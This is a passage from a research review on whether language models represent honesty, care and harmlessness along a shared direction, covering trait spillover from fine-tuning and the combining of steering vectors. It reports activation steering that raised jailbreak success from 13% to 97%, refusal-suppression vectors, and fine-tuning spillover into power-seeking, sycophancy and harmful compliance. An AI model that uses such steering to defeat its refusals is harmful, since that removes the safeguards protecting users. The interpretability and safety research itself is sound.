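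So the preference vector is closer to "good according to the current speaker" than to "good". If directions for honesty and harmlessness both contain it, they will have a positive cosine as long as the speaker values both, and a monitor based on that shared part could give the wrong answer once the model adopts a different persona. Gilg and colleagues don't claim the vector is unique, because several perpendicular probes also predicted the choices. Their steering method didn't work in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default persona hardly transferred to a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. An evaluative direction shared by all personas may therefore exist in only some models.

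### Training one trait changes others

If good traits share a direction, training a model to have one should strengthen the rest. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this on 24 traits in Qwen3.5 9B, its base model and the larger Nemotron 3 Super. They induced each trait with up to four methods: a system prompt, a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They call the resulting changes in all the other traits spillover, and measure them in standard deviations of the judge's scores on a log-odds scale.

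Traits other than the target changed about a quarter as much as the target. A factor analysis of 19 traits gave three groups whose members tend to move together. Together, the groups account for about half the variance, and all three appeared in every model.

| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | |
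| 2 | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

On this evidence, kindness and honesty belong to separate factors, as do narcissism and spite. This is limited evidence against a general good-bad axis, because two steps in the analysis favour separate factors. The researchers first subtracted the average spillover for each method, then rotated the factors with varimax, which keeps them uncorrelated and tends to divide a general factor into several narrower ones. Domingues and colleagues didn't rotate their components and found a single dominant one, but they measured only bad behaviour, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

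Sycophancy rises with narcissism and power-seeking, while agreeableness and caring about the user belong to a different factor. This fits the status-seeking formula better than the one based on flexibility and sentimentality, but correlations between behaviours don't show which directions a model combines.

Some of the spillover did not fit a simple idea of goodness. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over the three models. It also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user. Compliance may have risen because it overlaps with cooperation, as both involve going along with someone. However, fine-tuning changed all these behaviours whatever trait it targeted. The table compares the effect of cooperation training with two estimates of this general drift: the average effect of training on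 other traits and the effect of training on neutral examples.

| Behaviour | Cooperation training, three models | Average of other traits, Qwen3.5 9B | Neutral examples, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.52 | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The columns cover different sets of models, so subtracting one from another would be unreliable. Still, drift could account for much of the rise in harmful compliance and all of the loss of care. Cooperation itself may have only a small effect, or may even increase care.

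Spillover was also lopsided. Fine-tuning on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of fine-tuning one trait on the other poorly predicted the reverse effect, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Overlap between two trait directions is symmetric, so it can't explain this imbalance by itself.

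### Artefacts of prompts and extraction methods

Instructing a model to have a trait can itself add a component that is common across traits. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one, and the differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one benchmark from 13% to 97%, so the common component seems to represent following the system prompt more than any particular value.

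Contrasting two prompted poles should cancel this component, but only if the model follows both instructions equally well. Assistants tend to resist instructions to be cruel or dishonest. Suppose each trait has its own perpendicular direction uᵢ of length 1, and the compliance direction p, also of length 1, is stronger by 0.5 in the good responses than in the bad ones. The measured trait directions are then

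tᵢ = uᵢ + 0.5p

and any two of them have a cosine of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Uneven compliance alone could thus produce a positive cosine between honesty and kindness that isn't far below the averages of 0.24 to 0.38 for the four good traits in the seven-trait study.

Geng and colleagues ran into this problem. When their prompts contained only the name of a trait, the model tended not to act out the negative poles, so they added fictional characters. Filtering out weak responses also helps. On the 220 traits for which both kinds of prompt worked, the match with human ratings was 0.78 with characters and 0.64 without them, so the character names improve the match but aren't required for it.

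The choice of method can also determine whether a common axis appears. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They then extracted directions for the Big Five traits, a scheme similar to HEXACO. The five directions were nearly at right angles when they used regression to predict each trait's score from the activations, but tended to align when they took the direction of greatest variance in each trait's data.

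Neither result settles how the traits are related. The alignment is almost unavoidable, because the data for all five traits come from the same characters and differ only in how the researchers grouped them. Regression produces probe directions, which can show no shared component even when the traits have a large one. If two trait vectors have a cosine of c, and each probe must measure one trait without responding to the other, the two probes have a cosine of −c within the plane of the traits.

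### Artefacts of fine-tuning

In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B Base on each of 24 traits separately and also measured the average shift in its activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. A component common to all the fine-tunes made up 52% of the length of each shift.

The good and bad traits contained the same component, so the positive cosines among the good traits don't show that they share goodness. If this component makes up 52% of the length of each of 24 shifts, their average cosine should be about 0.24, nearly the 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found among moral foundations. Fine-tuning can't explain his result, because his directions came from contrasting texts within one model. The comparison shows only that cosines of this size can arise without evaluative content.

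The common component doesn't explain why no opposites appeared. If two fine-tunes shared it but otherwise moved in exactly opposite directions, their cosine would be −0.46, because the common part accounts for 0.27 (0.52²) of each shift's squared length and the rest for 0.73, and 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. None of the measured cosines was negative. When the researchers removed the common component, traits that the behavioural analysis had placed at opposite ends of a factor were no more opposed than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that version of the study, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

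This counts against the idea that fine-tuning moves a model back and forth along a good-bad axis. It counts less against the existence of such an axis, because the pairs were traits like caring about people and acquiring resources, not exact opposites like kind and cruel. A model may also have no occasion to be kind or cruel on a neutral prompt.

### Artefacts of training towards one persona

Companies train assistants to be honest, careful, friendly and harmless together. This training could create a common axis that reflects how far a response is from the Assistant, even if the model stored those traits separately before. The drift in Qwen3.5 9B fits this explanation. Across the 24 traits, the average change after fine-tuning correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo some of the assistant training, so several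 good traits can weaken together without sharing a direction for goodness. But drift doesn't explain all broad misalignment, because Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good answers hardly changed their misalignment score.

Lu and colleagues argue that the Assistant Axis mostly predates assistant training. The first role component in the base version of Gemma 2 27B was almost the same as in the assistant version, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. But both were measured on text generated by the assistant version, which already contained the contrast between professional and theatrical prose. In a second experiment, steering two base models along the axis made their outputs more likely to describe the speaker as a therapist or consultant and to mention traits such as friendliness. This suggests that the direction is associated with helpful people in base models too, but it might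 not be their leading axis if it were measured on text they had generated.

Some of the overlap between good traits is probably real. The directions in the 385-trait study contrast opposite poles in the same scenarios, which removes much of what could produce a false common component. They also agree with human ratings made without a language model. But that study found at least two evaluative dimensions, and the most prominent one concerned competence. The evidence for a single axis of moral goodness is much weaker, because compliance, drift and an assistant's manner can each make good traits look alike.

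One could remove estimated directions for all three and check whether honesty, kindness and fairness still overlap. This might remove too much, since a typical assistant is kind and honest. A better test would compare characters who are good but don't sound like an assistant, such as a foul-mouthed but loyal friend, with characters who are polite, organized and cruel. If the axis represents goodness, the friend should score higher than the cruel characters.

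## Steering with several trait vectors at once

If harmlessness is a weighted sum of honesty, non-manipulation and care, then steering a model with the same weighted sum of their vectors should have the same effect on its behaviour as steering with the harmlessness vector. Most experiments that add vectors test only whether a model can show two traits at once. For example, researchers can add two vectors to make a model answer briefly and in German, but those traits don't combine to form a broader concept. These experiments are still relevant because if trait vectors interfere with each other, their sum could fail to make a model harmless even if harmlessness is that sum.

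### Early attempts

van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, extracted vectors for five behaviours from Llama 2 7B Chat: wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They merged all five into one vector, using either the sum or the mean, with or without the strengths that had worked best for each vector alone. They then added or subtracted the result, which gave eight combinations.

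Most of the combinations failed. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, and adding the merged vector often reduced the model's opposition to immigration when it should have increased it. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking then changed about as much as they had with a single vector, although agreeableness and opposition to immigration remained unstable. The sycophancy vector hardly worked even on its own, so including it in the merged vector mostly pushed the model's activations in an irrelevant direction.

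### How two vectors interfere

Suppose the honesty vector u and the care vector v each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The table shows how far different pushes move the activation along each vector, measured by the dot product.

| Push | Movement along honesty | Movement along care |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.6 |
| u + v | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| u − v | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.625u + 0.625v | 1 | 1 |
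| 1.56u − 0.94v | 1 | 0 |

Adding both vectors at full strength moves the activation 1.6 units along each instead of the intended 1, and too strong a push can make the text incoherent. Adding one and subtracting the other moves it only 0.4 units each way, so much of the effect disappears. The last two rows correct for the overlap. Raising honesty by one unit without moving the activation along care takes a push of length 1.25, because part of the push has to cancel the care that comes with honesty.

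*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related theorem about adding one trait vector at full strength and a second at an adjustable strength. If their cosine a is not negative, a second strength slightly above 1 − a is enough to produce both traits. With a cosine of 0.6 this is about 0.4, because the first vector already moves the activation 0.6 units along the second. If the cosine is negative, no strength of the second vector works, but only because the first vector's strength is fixed. With a cosine of −0.5, adding both vectors at strength 2 moves the activation exactly 1 unit along each.

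Overlap also means that adding many trait vectors amplifies what they share more than what distinguishes them. Suppose six trait vectors each combine a shared part of length 0.5 with a distinctive part of length 1, and the distinctive parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. The shared part makes up 20% of each vector's squared length. In the sum, the shared parts add up to length 3 and the distinctive parts to only √6, or about 2.45, so the shared part makes up 60% of the squared length. Steering with a sum of good traits may therefore mostly push the model along whatever they share, which could be goodness or merely compliance with the system prompt.

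### Combining style vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several ways of combining vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as archaic language, rhetorical questions and a formal tone. They first tuned each vector separately, looking for the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100, and then combined the vectors in pairs. The table shows how far the average trait score, also out of 100, fell below the score with one vector.

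| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of length 1, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average vectors of length 1, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

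Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 points, and only the last two kept the text coherent. On longer writing tasks with four traits, most methods no longer produced the traits at all.

Some of this loss occurs because averaging four vectors adds each at only a quarter of its strength, which also explains why coherence rose as the researchers averaged more vectors of length 1. When two traits had different best layers, the first three methods all did the same thing, adding each vector at its own layer. Removing the overlap treats the two traits unequally. In the honesty and care example, it gives u + (v − 0.6u), which moves the activation 1 unit along honesty and 1.24 along care.

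Two trait vectors added together can steer a model almost as strongly as each does alone. *PERSONA* added vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", which are nearly at right angles. The model scored 87.9 and 44.8 on the two traits, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 with each vector alone. The two vectors' combined side effect on carelessness was roughly the sum of their separate side effects.

How well adding trait vectors appears to work can depend on the strength chosen. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) compares its method, which uses learned input tokens, with a baseline that adds difference-in-means vectors. The baseline multiplies each vector by 3, a value chosen for its performance on single behaviours. If three of these vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, their sum is √3 times as long as the single scaled vector that the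 researchers tuned.

### Does orthogonality make vectors combine?

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of vector in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One changed the language of the reply, another suppressed refusals, and the third made replies shorter. The researchers added each vector at the layer where it worked best and compared the results with those from written instructions for the same behaviour.

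The language and refusal-suppression vectors combined well, beating the instructions on average in all four models, but the language and conciseness vectors mostly did worse than the instructions. All the vectors were nearly orthogonal to each other, though those for language and conciseness overlapped slightly at late layers. Kang and colleagues therefore conjecture that vectors may have to be nearly orthogonal to combine. In the larger Qwen model, adding the refusal vector weakened language control only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it at late layers.

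The evidence for this conjecture is weak because the overlap was small and appeared mainly at late layers, while the researchers added the vectors at early and middle layers. The comparison with instructions also favours refusal suppression, because models often refuse harmful requests even when told to comply but readily follow an instruction to be brief. Combining all three vectors worked better than the instructions in every model, although that combination includes the pair that had done poorly.

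Orthogonality also isn't necessary for harmlessness to be a sum, since overlapping traits can add up to a broad direction too.

### Steering in orthogonal coordinates

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to remove interference by changing coordinates. They write an activation as

x = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the trait vectors and r is at right angles to both. They then treat c₁ and c₂ as the activation's coordinates. In this coordinate system the traits lie on perpendicular axes, whatever the original angle between them.

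Raising c₁ by 1 is the same as adding u₁, so changing coordinates doesn't by itself change the effect of addition. If the vectors have a cosine of 0.6, the activation still moves 0.6 units along u₂. The method differs from addition because it sets both coordinates to chosen values, regardless of their previous values. These can be, for example, the average coordinates of examples that have the trait.

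The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.87. For five pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, they measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the steering on the other. The variation averaged 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method. When they instead set the activation's position along each vector in turn, the variation averaged 0.36 for the trait set last and 0.98 for the trait set first.

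They also measured how far steering could move each trait while they steered the other one fully up or down. The average range was 1.6 to 1.8 with addition, 3.0 to 3.2 when they set the positions one after the other, and 3.2 to 3.5 when they used the orthogonal coordinates. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting positions instead of adding to them, and the orthogonal coordinates mainly removed the dependence on order.

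Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. Without steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered these figures to 46% and 26.5%. When steering towards warmth was added, the model preferred the warm answer 30% of the time with ordinary addition and 43% in the new coordinates, both still well below the original 61.5%. The training data contained few examples that were warm but not sycophantic, and changing coordinates can't make up for this.

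### Four values extracted in four ways

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used 1,255 questions about climate change to extract four values from Llama 3.1 8B, each in four ways. The values were accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations.

| Method | What it compares | Cosines between values | Condition number |
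|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Questions that do and don't involve the value | −0.11 to 0.20 | 1.75 |
| Difference in means | A persona that stresses the value and a neutral prompt | 0.58 to 0.80 | 16.4 |
| Single pair | One contrasting pair of prompts | 0.14 to 0.73 | 11.5 |
| First principal component | The main variation in contrasting activations | 0.26 to 0.77 | 11.3 |

Pan and colleagues summarize the overlap for the last three methods as 0.70 to 0.85, but their full results span the wider ranges in the table. The probe directions hardly overlapped with one another. They were nearly orthogonal to the difference-in-means directions for the same values, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09.

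The condition number summarizes how much several directions overlap. It is the largest eigenvalue of their table of cosines divided by the smallest. For two directions with a cosine of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 (moving along both together) and 0.4 (moving along one and against the other), so the condition number is 4. It is 1 for two directions at right angles and 39 for two with a cosine of 0.95.

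A high condition number makes the weights in a decomposition unreliable. Suppose harmlessness has a cosine of 0.8 with both honesty and care. If honesty and care have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, the least-squares weights are 0.5 each. Measurement errors that change the first two cosines to 0.85 and 0.75 would change the weights to 0.63 and 0.38. If honesty and care had a cosine of 0.95, the correct weights would be 0.41 each, but the same errors would change them to 1.41 and −0.59, so harmlessness would seem to consist of honesty minus care.

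Whether a concept seems to decompose can also depend on the extraction method. Based on the published cosines, the share of the future-ethics direction that lies in the span of the other three value directions is 0.72 for difference-in-means directions and 0.05 for probes. All four probe directions together would account for less than 0.02 of the difference-in-means direction for future ethics. With the same model and questions, one could therefore conclude that future ethics is mostly made up of the other values or that it is almost independent of them.

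Besides using different formulas, the two methods measure different things. The probes detect whether a question raises a value, while the difference-in-means directions measure how the model's state changes when a prompt tells it to stress that value. All four difference-in-means directions also subtract the activations for the same neutral prompt, which alone can make unrelated directions overlap. Pan and colleagues interpret the common part as a general tendency to be opinionated. A cleaner comparison would apply both formulas to the same labels.

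The choice of method also mattered in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), which extracted vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape. Steering succeeded if the model reported, for example, a blue triangle instead of a red square without changing its report of the other objects. Vectors based on average activations succeeded 78.1% of the time in a Qwen model and 75.3% in a Gemma model, while ordinary probe vectors succeeded 0% of the time in both. The paper takes this as a sign that models combine colour and shape by addition. But each vector came from a whole object, so the result doesn't show that adding a "blue" vector to a "triangle" vector gives a "blue triangle" vector.

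### Correcting for the overlap

Pan and colleagues then adjusted the weights so that each push moved the activation by the requested amount along every value direction, as in the last row of the honesty and care table. A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the steered answer emphasized the target value more, minus the same percentage averaged over the other three values.

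With difference-in-means directions in Llama 3.2 3B, the correction raised this score from 5.9 to 14.0 points. It worked mainly by suppressing the other values, whose average fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the target percentage rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Spreading the vectors across layers, as van der Weij and colleagues had suggested, scored only 1.5 points.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value differ from those that steer it. This fits the low cosines but not all of the steering results. In the 3-billion-parameter model, uncorrected probe directions scored 5.8, almost the same as the 5.9 for difference-in-means directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither type of direction had much effect without the correction.

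Most of these experiments targeted one value at a time. In those that targeted two or three at once, which is closer to building a broad concept from parts, the correction raised the average score by 4.5 points. The 95% interval ran from −1.9 to 11.1, so the improvement could be chance. For technology and future ethics, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, the correction slightly lowered the score.

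### Directions that hold up across datasets

Adding trait vectors helps little if each one works only on the data it came from. In November 2026, Karlekar and colleagues introduced CARE, a method that splits a concept's direction into a part that is the same in every context and a perpendicular part for each context, and fits all the parts jointly.

To test it, they linked the concept to the context in the training data. In one task, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple sentences and 95% of plural subjects in sentences with a relative clause. In another, harmless requests were mostly direct and harmful ones mostly disguised as role-play or hypotheticals. They then removed or reversed the link in the test data. The table shows each direction's accuracy on the test examples.

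| Task and model | Direction | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | CARE, common part | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful or harmless, Gemma 2B | Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Harmful or harmless, Gemma 2B | CARE, common part | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

The difference-in-means direction for singular and plural evidently detected relative clauses. On a separate dataset of harmful and harmless requests, CARE's common part was right 79.7% of the time in Gemma 2B, compared with 65.2% for the difference in means. The common part's accuracy was lower in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 44% to 52% with the link reversed, depending on the layer.

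A direction that classifies badly can still steer well. With the link reversed, adding the GPT-2 difference-in-means direction made the model prefer the wrong verb form. Adding CARE's common part did not, although that part classified the sentences far more accurately.

If the honest and caring examples were mostly direct requests, adding their difference-in-means vectors would also strengthen the representation of "direct request". Using only the part of each vector that is common across contexts would reduce this risk. One could also decompose the context-specific parts separately to see whether harmlessness breaks down into different traits in role-play.

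### When vectors add but effects don't

Adding vectors to an activation is linear, but the layers that process the result are not. Each layer rescales the activation, so adding a large vector in one direction shrinks the activation's components in other directions. Many of a layer's units also stay at zero until their input passes a threshold.

Suppose a later layer increases a reply's harmlessness by max(0, h + c − 1), where h and c are the strengths of honesty and care and both start at 0. Raising only one of them to 1 has no effect, but raising both to 1 increases harmlessness by 1. The effects don't add, even if the harmlessness vector is exactly the sum of the honesty and care vectors. With saturation, either vector alone has the full effect, and adding the other changes nothing.

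Conversely, the effects of trait vectors can add even when the broad vector is not the sum of those vectors. Suppose the model's harmlessness depends on h + c + s, where h, c and s are the strengths of honesty, care and a separate safety concept whose direction is at right angles to the other two. Adding 1 to both honesty and care then has the same effect on harmlessness as adding 2 to safety, even though the safety direction has no component along honesty or care.

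This nonlinearity matters at the strengths researchers use. Pan and colleagues had to shift activations by about 15% of their length to change the model's answers noticeably, but a linear approximation of the effect was accurate only below 1%. A vector's effect also varied widely between questions, and their corrected vectors worked better on questions that already raised the target value.

Steering can also change an internal measurement without changing the text much. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered model reread the output and measured how strongly each concept registered. In one test, steering moved this measurement by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge found no difference in 95–98% of comparisons. Comparisons between a sum of trait vectors and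 a broad vector should therefore include behaviour as well as activations.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to steer a model with a sum of separately extracted trait vectors and compare the result with the vector for the broad concept, though several come close. Yu and colleagues steered with sums of SAE latents for the moral foundations, but they chose latents that were similar to the vector they were trying to explain. Joad and colleagues compared categories of refusal with one another but didn't compare their sum with general refusal. van der Weij and colleagues found that a general coding vector worked about as well as one for Python, but didn't compare the general vector with a sum of vectors for several programming languages.

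Pan and colleagues have most of what a pilot study would need. They grouped twelve narrow values into four broad ones and extracted vectors at both levels. Social justice, for example, covers fairness to people alive today, care, fair procedures and liberty. Researchers could add these four narrow vectors and compare the sum's effects with those of the social-justice vector. This would be a useful positive control because Pan and colleagues defined the broad value by its parts. If even this sum failed to reproduce the broad vector's effects, a similar failure for harmlessness would provide little evidence about whether harmlessness breaks down into simpler traits.

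In the main experiment, researchers would extract vectors for harmlessness, honesty, non-manipulation and care, using examples that vary each trait separately and prompts that mention neither harmlessness nor refusal. They would need two independently written sets of examples, with several hundred examples on each side. They would fit the weights on the first set and fix them before any steering, then steer with each vector in the table below. Its entries show what each account of harmlessness predicts, assuming that the model responds roughly linearly.

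| Vector added | Harmlessness is a sum of the traits | Harmlessness is what good traits share | Harmlessness has separate content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three traits | Same effects as the harmlessness vector | Similar effects | Some effects missing |
| Sum of three unrelated good traits, such as punctuality, wit and patience | Much weaker effects | Similar effects | Some effects missing |
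| Remainder of the harmlessness vector | No effect | A weaker form of the same effects | Distinct effects, such as more refusals |

The unrelated traits are the most important control, because steering with any set of good traits might make a model more harmless by strengthening what those traits have in common. The harmlessness vector from the second set of examples would give the noise ceiling.

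A sum of trait vectors can steer more strongly than the broad vector, as most of the sums for the moral foundations did, so the researchers should give each vector the same length and test several strengths. The outcomes they measure should include help with harmful requests, refusals of benign ones, lying under pressure, manipulation, concern for the user and coherence.

The researchers should also steer with each trait alone and in pairs. If the effect of honesty and care together differs from the sum of their separate effects, later layers are combining them nonlinearly. A mismatch between the weighted sum and the harmlessness vector at high strengths would then be weak evidence against decomposition. Comparing the two at the lowest strengths that still change behaviour would be more informative.
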